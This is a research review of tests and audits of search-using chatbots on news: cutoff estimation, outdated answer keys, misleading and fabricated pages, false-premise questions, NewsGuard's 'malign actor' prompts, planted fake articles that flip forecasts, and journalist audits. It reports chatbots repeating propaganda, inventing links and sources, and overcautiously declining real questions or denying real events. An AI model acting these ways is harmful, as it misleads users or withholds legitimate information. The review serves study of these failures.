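The gain from search depends partly on how well a model uses the search tool. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 0.5%.

Results also depend on the search tool. When the researchers switched to the developers' own search services, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40%. They could not tell why, because the developers disclose little about how these services work.

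GPT-5.2's score of 90% also suggests that at most about a tenth of the answer key is wrong. The true share could be higher, because GPT-5.2 may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.1, which wrote the key.

### Guessable questions

Models answered up to 21.5% of the LiveNewsBench questions correctly with search off, although the events should have been too recent for them to know. One question was which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock that smugglers allegedly used. GPT-5.2 and other models correctly inferred that it was the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations.

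A tester could remove every question that a model answers correctly without search (closed-book). But if the tester filters with the same models being tested, their closed-book scores will automatically be zero. The tester should filter with other models and still report a closed-book score.

Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published the same day. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. In a comparison, the models scored 51% to 61% with search off and 89% to 97% with search on.

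The researchers also removed the answer options from one day's questions, and average accuracy with search on fell from 87% to about 71%. Multiple choice probably understates how much search helps, because answer options help most when a model has no evidence.

Asking for specific details reduces guessing. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) bases 200 of its 400 questions on single facts from articles published on 17 or 18 November 2025. Some of these facts may still not be new to the models, since earlier reports could have hinted at the events.

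### Finding a model's cutoff from its answers

A tester needs a reliable date for a model's cutoff to choose events that happened after it. *LLMLagBench* estimates this date from the model's knowledge of dated events. It drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news published between 2021 and 2025, and by October 2025 it had kept 1,713 of them, about seven per week. It excludes questions about scheduled events, such as when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022.

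The model answers every question without search and may write "I don't know". A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement with the key. A statistical method called PELT then looks for dates when the average score changes abruptly. It splits the series into periods and, in a common form, chooses the split that minimises

(sum of squared differences between each score and its period's average) + β × (number of breaks).

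The penalty β stops the method from adding a break at every small fluctuation. Suppose a model's scores over eight weeks are 1.6, 1.7, 1.5, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1. With no break, the squared differences add up to 3.96. A break after the fourth week reduces them to 0.04, and adding the penalty brings the total to 1.04. A second break would reduce the squared differences by at most 0.04 but add another 1 in penalty, so the method adds only one break.

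For Grok 4, PELT found breaks in November 2024 and January 2025, close to the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found one in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff.

A model's score can drop after a certain date because its training data ended there, or because its developers trained it to decline questions about later events, even if it may have seen some reports of them. *LLMLagBench* therefore counts refusals separately. After the last break, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined 13%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 points out of 2 in this period, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

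Some breaks may also come from the questions. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder then, or the web data that many developers share may have changed. The February 2023 boundary for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore doubtful.

### Search gains on fast-changing questions

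LiveNewsBench leaves out facts that may change again. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such facts. The project, TREK, combines 144 questions: 49 from FreshQA, 64 from SealQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, whose questions require several rounds of searching. The table shows the results for six of the 13 models, all set to high reasoning effort.

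| Model | Search off | Search on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 |

Search helped every model, but Qwen3-8B gained very little. It gained 46 points on LiveNewsBench, so its small gain here is probably due more to the difficulty of the questions than to an inability to search.

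Differences in knowledge cutoff also affect the gains from search. Ninety-one of the questions refer to 2025. GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is August 2025, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is January 2025, so search could give Gemini more new information.

With 144 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about eight points. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini could therefore be due to chance.

The models also used different search services. Claude and GPT models used their developers' own services, while the open models used Tavily, a commercial service. Gemini searched through an OpenAI model because outsiders cannot see the results from Google's tool.

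The choice of search service determined whether search helped GPT-5.4. Its accuracy was 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's service, but 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B improved by 15 to 31 percentage points with each of the four services tested.

*Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) also found that built-in search was the most accurate option on FreshQA for all five models it tested. This does not hold in general, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly with Anthropic's search service on LiveNewsBench. A gain from search applies to a particular model and search service, so a report should name both.

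### Rerunning the failures

A wrong answer with search on could mean that the model never found the right page, or that it found the page and still answered incorrectly. Hu and colleagues use two tests to separate these cases.

In the first test, a program checks whether the search results included the pages that contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If they didn't, a judge model reads the queries. A query for the wrong person or year counts as a query error, while a sensible query that didn't return the pages counts as a retrieval error.

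The second test reruns the model with only the correct pages. If the model still answers incorrectly, the program records an error of interpretation. If it answers correctly, it is run again with the pages from its original search added. A wrong answer on this run counts as distraction, because the model answered correctly without those pages. The original wrong answer can receive a label from each test.

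Of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers analysed, 88.9% involved an error after retrieval and 27.8% involved an error in the query or the retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main cause. The program's labels agreed closely with human reviewers' labels (kappa = 0.93).

These percentages are based on few cases. The published significance tests imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, some reruns may have failed by chance.

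Suzgun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their BBC questions. They attributed 71.5% of 1,497 errors to retrieval. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant, and in 32.7%, it relied on a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of this disagreement. Each BBC question asked for one detail from a story published hours earlier, so finding the right report was most of the task. TREK's questions concern facts that have changed over time, so a search often returns several conflicting versions.

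The methods differ too. Suzgun and colleagues had three judge models sort each error into a single category, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. They didn't rerun the chatbots with the correct page, so they couldn't tell whether a chatbot would have answered correctly if it had found that page.

### Adding misleading pages

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a controlled version of their test. Each model receives the correct pages and up to 20 misleading ones, and cannot search. One question concerns the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys, and its misleading pages are of four kinds:

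- an outdated page, which says that two people are tied with four wins each
- an off-topic page, which names the artist with the most wins, although the question is not limited to artists
- a republished page, which repeats the old tie under a new date
- a fabricated page, which gives the record to someone else.

The off-topic pages are real but answer a slightly different question. The researchers preferred recent ones so that a model couldn't succeed just by relying on the newest page.

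| Pages provided | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-topic pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered the models' scores by six or seven points, while all four kinds of misleading pages together, with their addresses hidden, lowered them by about 36. The number of misleading pages was similar throughout, so the difference comes mainly from their type. Earlier tests that used only outdated pages therefore made the task look easier than it is.

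The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the addresses of correct and fake pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

The fake pages had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which are easier to recognize as fake than those of most real misinformation. Hiding all the addresses makes the fakes too hard to recognize, because it removes a clue that people normally have.

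Asking a model to screen the pages before answering helped against fake pages. With page addresses visible, screening raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. But when the only bad pages were outdated or off-topic, screening lowered its accuracy slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%, perhaps because it also removed correct pages.

### Answer keys that go out of date

The best model in this test scored 71% even when it was given only the correct pages. Part of the shortfall may come from the answer key, which the researchers took from the three original sets without updating. When they checked the wrong answers by hand, they found errors in the key, and 86% of these errors came from changes in the world. The answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the cited page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

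An outdated answer key lowers the scores of models that search well. Suppose ten answers in a set of 100 have changed since the tester wrote the key. A model with search gives the current answer to 90 questions, including nine of the ten whose answers changed. Those nine count as wrong under the old key, so the model scores 81% instead of 90%.

Without search, the model answers 50 of the 100 questions as its training data would, including five whose answers have since changed. The old answer key marks all 50 as correct, although only 45 still are. The measured gain from search is therefore 31 points instead of 45.

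Any fixed answer key about changing facts will develop this problem. Testers can limit it by putting a date in each question, recording when each answer holds, and rechecking every answer just before the test. For the FreshQA and SealQA questions, TREK told the models which year to answer for, but a year is too broad for facts that change every few weeks.

LiveNewsBench asks only about settled facts, such as who carried out an attack, so its answer key should stay correct longer. However, it can't show whether a model gives last year's answer when asked who holds an office now.

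### Separating outdated, misread and invented answers

Most question sets record only that an answer was wrong, not whether it was outdated, misread from a source or invented. A grader could tell these errors apart if the answer key listed earlier answers as well as the current one and the tester saved the pages the model retrieved.

Suppose Reyes replaced Hale as mayor of the invented town of Port Halvery in May, and a tester asks who the mayor is. The grader compares the answer with the current mayor's name, then with the names of earlier mayors, and finally with the saved pages.

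| Answer | What the grader finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes | Matches the current value | Correct |
| Hale | Matches an earlier value | Outdated |
| Brook | Matches neither, but a saved page names Brook as mayor of the next town | Misread |
| Castell | Matches neither and appears on none of the saved pages | Invented |
| "I could not confirm this" | Gives no name | Abstained |

The saved pages also help explain an outdated answer. If one still names Hale, the model may have relied on it, and if none does, the name probably came from the model's training data. An answer that the mayor has not changed needs its own label, because it denies a real event.

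A judge model should grade answers against the answer key, not its own knowledge. *LLMLagBench* warns that a judge could give full marks to an answer claiming that the boxer George Foreman is still alive, even though the key gives the date of his death in March 2025.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and company executives. Their answer key listed the old and new values of each fact, and they sorted answers into correct, outdated, other and abstained. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. None of the studies in this section tested a model released since September 2026, so they don't show how much search helps flagships such as Claude Opus 5.5.

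In one task, the models judged claims that gave either the old or the new value. With search off, accuracy ranged from 46% to 58%, about the same as guessing. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

These figures leave out abstentions, so they understate the gain from search. Luna's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 97.5% with OpenAI's own search, but without search it gave a verdict on only 345 of about 450 claims. The share of all claims it judged correctly rose from about 43% to 96%.

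Most of the remaining errors occurred when a model relied on the short excerpts in its search results. Unlike some consumer products, Luna always searched, but in more than half the cases it didn't open any pages. For example, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced Alex Chriss as head of PayPal, it confirmed that Chriss was still in the role.

When all the models worked from the same fixed search results, 6.4% of the answers based only on excerpts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited an opened page. This gap partly reflects differences between models, because the weakest one, Qwen3-8B, was also the least likely to open a page.

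A smaller experiment with 50 claims about athletes isolates the effect better. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page in a list of search results, it opened no pages and accepted 14 of the 50 outdated claims. When the researchers put the page into the prompt, the model accepted none. Qwen3-8B accepted 16 of 49 outdated claims in the first setup and 8 of 49 in the second.

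## Tests with false premises and planted false news

In some tests, researchers supply the falsehood. They ask about something that doesn't exist, ask a question that assumes an event that never happened, or add a false article to the pages a system reads. This is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

An assistant can fail by inventing a falsehood or by repeating one. If a tester makes up an animal and the assistant describes its habitat, the assistant must have invented the description, because nobody had written one. But when Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so an assistant that also blamed Ukraine would be repeating their claim.

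To avoid inventing things, a model has to recognise when it has no information about a subject, but to avoid repeating falsehoods, it has to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. By that definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training data is wrong but isn't hallucinating.

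### Things that don't exist

In one HalluLens test, each prompt is a request for information about something that doesn't exist. The researchers made 8,000 fake names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, by mixing parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They used language models to generate another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products. A judge model classifies whether each answer treats the thing as real, and the share of answers that do is the false acceptance rate. The judge agreed with people in about 95% of cases.

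The acceptance rate depends heavily on the kind of name. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products, and all 13 models accepted the mixed names more often. The average rate across the two sets ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B. The models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

A few of the made-up names may belong to real things. Bang and colleagues checked the species names against a database of about 145,000 records, but biologists have named far more species than that. They also searched the web for each of the businesses, events and products, but a search might miss a small bookshop.

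The wording of the question also affects how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a similar test, six models hallucinated in 33.4% of their answers when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking what something means implies that it exists. A test that asks only whether things exist will therefore underestimate how often models hallucinate with users who take a false premise for granted.

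### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat such claims. Each round uses ten claims spreading online. According to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*, every chatbot receives 30 prompts in three styles. A neutral prompt asks for the facts, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details, and a "malign actor" prompt is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation.

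NewsGuard sorts answers by whether the chatbot debunks the claim, declines to address it (a "non-response") or repeats it. An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution still counts as a repeat.

In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses repeating a false claim rises from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fall from 31% to zero. The table compares these two rounds with the first one and those in NewsGuard's *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column shows what NewsGuard calls the fail rate, the sum of repeats and non-responses.

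| Round | Repeated | Declined | Debunked | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 42% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Whether chatbots got better or worse depends on which months are compared. The share of answers that repeated false claims nearly doubled between the two Augusts but fell from 30% to 20% between the two Julys. The fail rate fell in both comparisons. Between the two Augusts, chatbots stopped declining to answer, and they both repeated and debunked false claims more often. Among the answers that took a position, the share that repeated false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across all answers.

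NewsGuard blames web search, which exposes chatbots to unreliable sites, some of them set up to spread propaganda. In the August 2025 round, six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact a Russian influence operation's claim that a Moldovan politician had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. Copilot stopped quoting one Russian network's sites directly in March 2025, but then used the network's social media posts as sources.

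This explanation is plausible, but the monitor's results don't confirm it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed their chatbots to decline fewer prompts. The models and the claims tested changed over the year too, so comparing the two rounds doesn't isolate the effect of search.

More recent figures are sparse. In the January 2026 round of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The public page for the May 2026 round lists the 11 chatbots and the number of claims (ten), but no rate.

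### Ten claims at a time

Each of the ten claims accounts for a tenth of the score. If NewsGuard replaced two claims that every chatbot debunks with two that chatbots repeat in three-quarters of their answers, the overall rate of repeating false claims would rise by 15 percentage points, even if no chatbot had changed. The rate rose by the same amount between July and August 2025.

Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 3 of its 30 answers (10%) and ChatGPT in 12 (40%). If the answers were independent, the plausible ranges would be about 4% to 26% for Claude and 25% to 58% for ChatGPT. The true ranges are wider, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim in response to one prompt is likely to repeat it in response to others. The data can roughly separate the best chatbots from the worst, but not ChatGPT from Copilot, which repeated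 false claims in 11 answers.

Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 14 of 30 answers a year later, a change too large to dismiss as noise. NewsGuard's report doesn't explain the change (Euronews, 2025). The product may have become worse, or the new claims may have been harder for it.

NewsGuard takes the claims from its own database, so the rate applies to falsehoods it has chosen to catalogue, not to ordinary news questions. Some of these falsehoods are hard even for journalists to detect. One claim in the June 2025 round was that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard notes that *The Telegraph* and News.com.au had carried the story, and it gives News.com.au its top trust score of 100. An assistant that relayed the story from this highly rated outlet therefore failed, which is an error but a different one from believing a propaganda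 site.

The overall rate also combines cases where a chatbot accepts a false claim as true with cases where it follows an instruction to write one. A chatbot that writes a false news story for a malign actor may have detected that the story is false. Separate rates for the three prompt styles would show how often people who ask in good faith receive false information.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. Its page on the monitor also offers "Bespoke Red Teaming", which uses a similar method, and high failure rates make such a service look more necessary. This doesn't show that the company skewed its results, but it chooses the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers, and readers have to submit their contact details to get the full reports, which makes independent checking harder.

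### Chatbots compared with search engines

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR put the same questions to chatbots and search engines, because a failure rate for chatbots alone doesn't show whether people would do better without them. The test, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025, which NewsGuard supplied along with fact-checks. NPR asked a neutral question about each story, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading one, such as why it had happened.

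NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR graded the answers and collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the false story. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the story uncritically.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%) and the search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%). Both standards are lenient. A page of results passes if it has one good link, even if the user never clicks on it, and a chatbot's answer is not a complete failure if it includes one correct remark.

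The pooled figure for search engines includes Yandex, a Russian engine. If Yandex had produced 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots. The overall gap is also based on only 15 stories, so a different selection could change it considerably.

The 62 AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either, failing to challenge the false story more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those.

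In NPR's test, the chatbots fully debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, so about a quarter of their answers were muddled or wrong. That is close to NewsGuard's January 2026 figure, when 28% of answers repeated false claims, although NewsGuard's monitor also covers weaker chatbots and includes malign prompts.

The grade an answer receives can depend on the tester's rules, as one of Meta AI's answers shows. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, so propagandists had invented the *Le Point* article, not the model. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted such answers as neither debunks nor complete failures, but NewsGuard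 counts a claim as repeated even if the answer includes a caveat.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary users receive false information. Google also said that some of its answers had since changed, and the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Nobody can therefore rerun the test exactly, and better answers to those questions would not show that the products had improved at handling new falsehoods.

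Both tests may be easier than real life because fact-checkers had already examined the claims. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, as Abu-Fadel reports. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

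### When a false report is the only report

Forecasting systems allow tests of the opposite case, in which no other source contradicts the falsehood. These systems read the news and estimate, for example, how a share price will move or who will win an election. Two 2026 studies added fabricated articles to the news that such systems read and measured how often the forecast changed.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about shares and 308 from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. When a model's original forecast went against a fabricated article, reading the article reversed the forecast in 82% of cases for shares and 74% for the other questions. To allow for chance, the researchers also reran the share questions without an article, and 17% of the comparable forecasts reversed.

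They then put a genuine article from the same period in the same position. It changed 22% of decisions about shares, compared with 64% for the fabricated article. On the other questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. (These are lower than the reversal rates partly because they also include forecasts that already agreed with the article.)

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the effect comes from the fabricated claim, not from adding a new document. But the fabricated articles addressed the exact question and supported one answer, while the genuine ones were simply news that the system hadn't retrieved. A genuine report of equally important news might have changed just as many forecasts, and appropriately so. The control therefore shows that models respond to relevant claims, but not that they respond more strongly to false ones.

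The models rarely expressed doubt about the fabricated event. When they retrieved news once and made a single forecast, they gave the event as a reason in 95% of their explanations and questioned it in only 6%. The prompt included instructions to weigh evidence but none to check it, so adding a question about whether the event was real might make them more cautious.

In those tests, the researchers gave the article to the model, but in others the systems had to find it themselves. On 60 of the share questions, a simple system that searched once retrieved the article in 17% of runs. Two systems with many searching agents, which the researchers rebuilt from published descriptions, retrieved it in 88% and 90% of runs. These two systems therefore read the article more often, but alongside more genuine news. They reversed 33% and 41% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article.

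The article shifted forecasts towards the side it supported, whether or not that side was right, so accuracy gains on some questions offset losses on others. A tester who looked only at average accuracy could have missed that a single article was changing the system's forecasts.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in three systems built on small open models. A single fabricated article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% mark. Five fabricated articles changed 74% of one system's forecasts, but five balanced articles on the same topic changed 30%, so part of the effect came from adding relevant text of any kind.

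The articles had almost the same effect whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure site as the publisher. The larger models in the TREK experiment, by contrast, relied heavily on web addresses when dealing with misleading pages.

### Pairing false events with true ones

Every claim in NewsGuard's monitor and NPR's test is false, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by denying everything. That chatbot would be useless for news, because it would also deny real events, as some assistants did when the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A test therefore needs true events as well as false ones, and a score that gives equal weight to both:

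balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of false events rejected + share of true events accepted).

Suppose a test has 50 false events and 50 true ones. A system that rejects every event gets all the false events right and all the true ones wrong, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%. A system that accepts every event also scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random, on average. If the test had 90 false events and 10 true ones, the system that rejects every event would get 90% of the answers right, but its balanced accuracy would still be 50%.

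The true events also have to be surprising, or a system that rejects whatever sounds unlikely, without checking anything, can look reliable. Suppose such a system rejects 45 of the 50 false events. If the true events are routine, such as scheduled elections and ordinary court rulings, it might accept 48 of 50 and have a balanced accuracy of 93%. If they are as startling as the false ones, it might accept only 10 and score 55%.

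The HalluLens results show how much adding true items can change a ranking. Another part of the benchmark has questions about real subjects covered by Wikipedia, and the models should be able to answer them. The last column below is the average of two shares: the fake names that a model rejected and the questions about real subjects that it attempted.

| Model | Fake names accepted | Real questions declined | Average |
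|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% | 58% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks cautious if only the fake names are counted, but it also declined most of the real questions and has the lowest average. GPT-4o moves from fourth to first when the real questions are included. The average is only a rough guide, because the real questions ask for specific facts while the fake ones ask for a description, and many of the attempted answers were wrong. A fairer test would use the same wording to ask about real but obscure animals and medicines. It would also have shown that the Gemma models declined to describe any medicine, real or fake. *PhantomBench* likewise found that models which often abstained on non-existent concepts tended to abstain more on real ones.

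The same problem affects tests of whether models can recognise false news. Zhang and Stadie showed four models individual passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 76%. On the fabricated passages alone, GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, flagging 92% while the other three models flagged all of them. But GLM wrongly flagged only 20% of the genuine passages, compared with 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. GLM therefore had the highest balanced accuracy, at 86%, and Claude had the lowest, at 66%.

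Testers should present each item separately, whether true or false. When the researchers showed the models five passages and told them that exactly one was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models could compare the passages and choose the most suspicious one, but a user who asks about a single news report gives the assistant no other passages to compare and doesn't say that anything is fabricated.

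## Audits of consumer assistants by journalists and fact-checkers

Journalists and fact-checkers usually test assistants with questions that ordinary people might ask, often in the products those people use. Reported error rates range from about 5% to more than 60%, partly because auditors set different tasks and count different things as errors.

### Finding the source of a news story

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This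 made 1,600 queries, each with a definite right answer.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to the study, as quoted by Social Media Today. Government Technology reports that Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok-3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT Search gave incorrect information for 134 of its 200 excerpts. The tools were bad at declining to answer when they didn't know, and the paid ones gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

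The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, but the test can't show how much better Google is than the chatbots, because it left out every excerpt on which Google failed.

Some of the publishers also use a robots.txt file to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. A tool that complies may be unable to read the article, and should then decline to answer. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect a failure to abstain more than a failure to search. Not every tool seems to have complied. According to TechStory, Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocks its crawler.

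Reports differ on how many of Grok-3's links failed. TechStory reports that 154 of 200 led to error pages, while Columbia Journalism Review, in a separate article about Grok, counts 102 that returned error 404 (page not found). The larger figure may include other kinds of error. By either count, at least half of the links failed. The original articles were online, so most of the failed links were probably fabricated or corrupted rather than outdated.

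Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor, set a task closer to everyday use than identifying an excerpt. Every day for four weeks, he asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek and Aria to list the five most important news events in Quebec, rank and summarise them, and link directly to an article about each.

Roy collected 839 answers, according to Telepolis' *Taki eksperyment to ostrzeżenie. Chatboty nie radzą sobie z jednym*. Seven systems each producing one list a day for 28 days would give only 196 lists, so an "answer" probably means a single news item. Only 37% of the answers were correct and had the right web address. The other 63% included fabrications, but also incomplete addresses and distorted versions of real reports.

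In one case, Gemini cited a news site called examplefictif.ca, which doesn't exist. It also reported that Quebec's school bus drivers had gone on strike in September 2025, when in fact a technical problem had taken buses made by Lion Electric off the road. The site's name is close to the French for "fictitious example", so Gemini may have written a placeholder instead of a real address.

### Rating whole answers

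The EBU and the BBC had journalists judge complete answers to 30 questions based on real search queries, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. One broadcaster tested in two languages, so a full set would have had 2,760 answers (30 questions × 4 assistants × 23 rounds of testing). The journalists rated 2,709 of these, plus 353 answers to local-interest questions, which the main results exclude.

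The 271 journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- whether the facts and any direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's own reporting
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert.

For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments in a story did not affect the rating.

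To make the ratings consistent, the organisers hid the assistants' names and gave the journalists written and video briefings with examples of each rating. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence for every significant issue was clear and its category correct, and a central team made a further check.

These reviews can remove false alarms, but they are less likely to find serious errors that the first journalist missed. The EBU also gives no figure for how often two journalists would rate the same answer alike. Differences in strictness affect the overall rate more than the comparison between assistants, because every broadcaster rated all four. Hiding the assistants' names can't prevent journalists from being strict with assistants in general. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their content.

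The following table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The accuracy column covers facts but not quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

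Including inaccurate quotations raises the overall share of answers with accuracy problems from 17% to 20%. If minor issues are included too, 81% of the answers had some kind of problem.

Gemini raises the averages considerably. About 34% of the other assistants' answers had a significant issue, and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main fault was that 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, journalists also found wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, such as "according to RTVE" next to a link to another outlet or no link.

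The wording of the questions may have caused part of this problem. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reports. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks on their sites during the test, so the assistants had better access to their reporting than usual.

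The 31% rate for sourcing includes missing links and real pages that don't support the claim, so it is not a fabrication rate. Journalists found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had linked to pages that never existed, including some on the broadcasters' own sites, but the EBU doesn't give a count. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link would think it had quietly removed an article.

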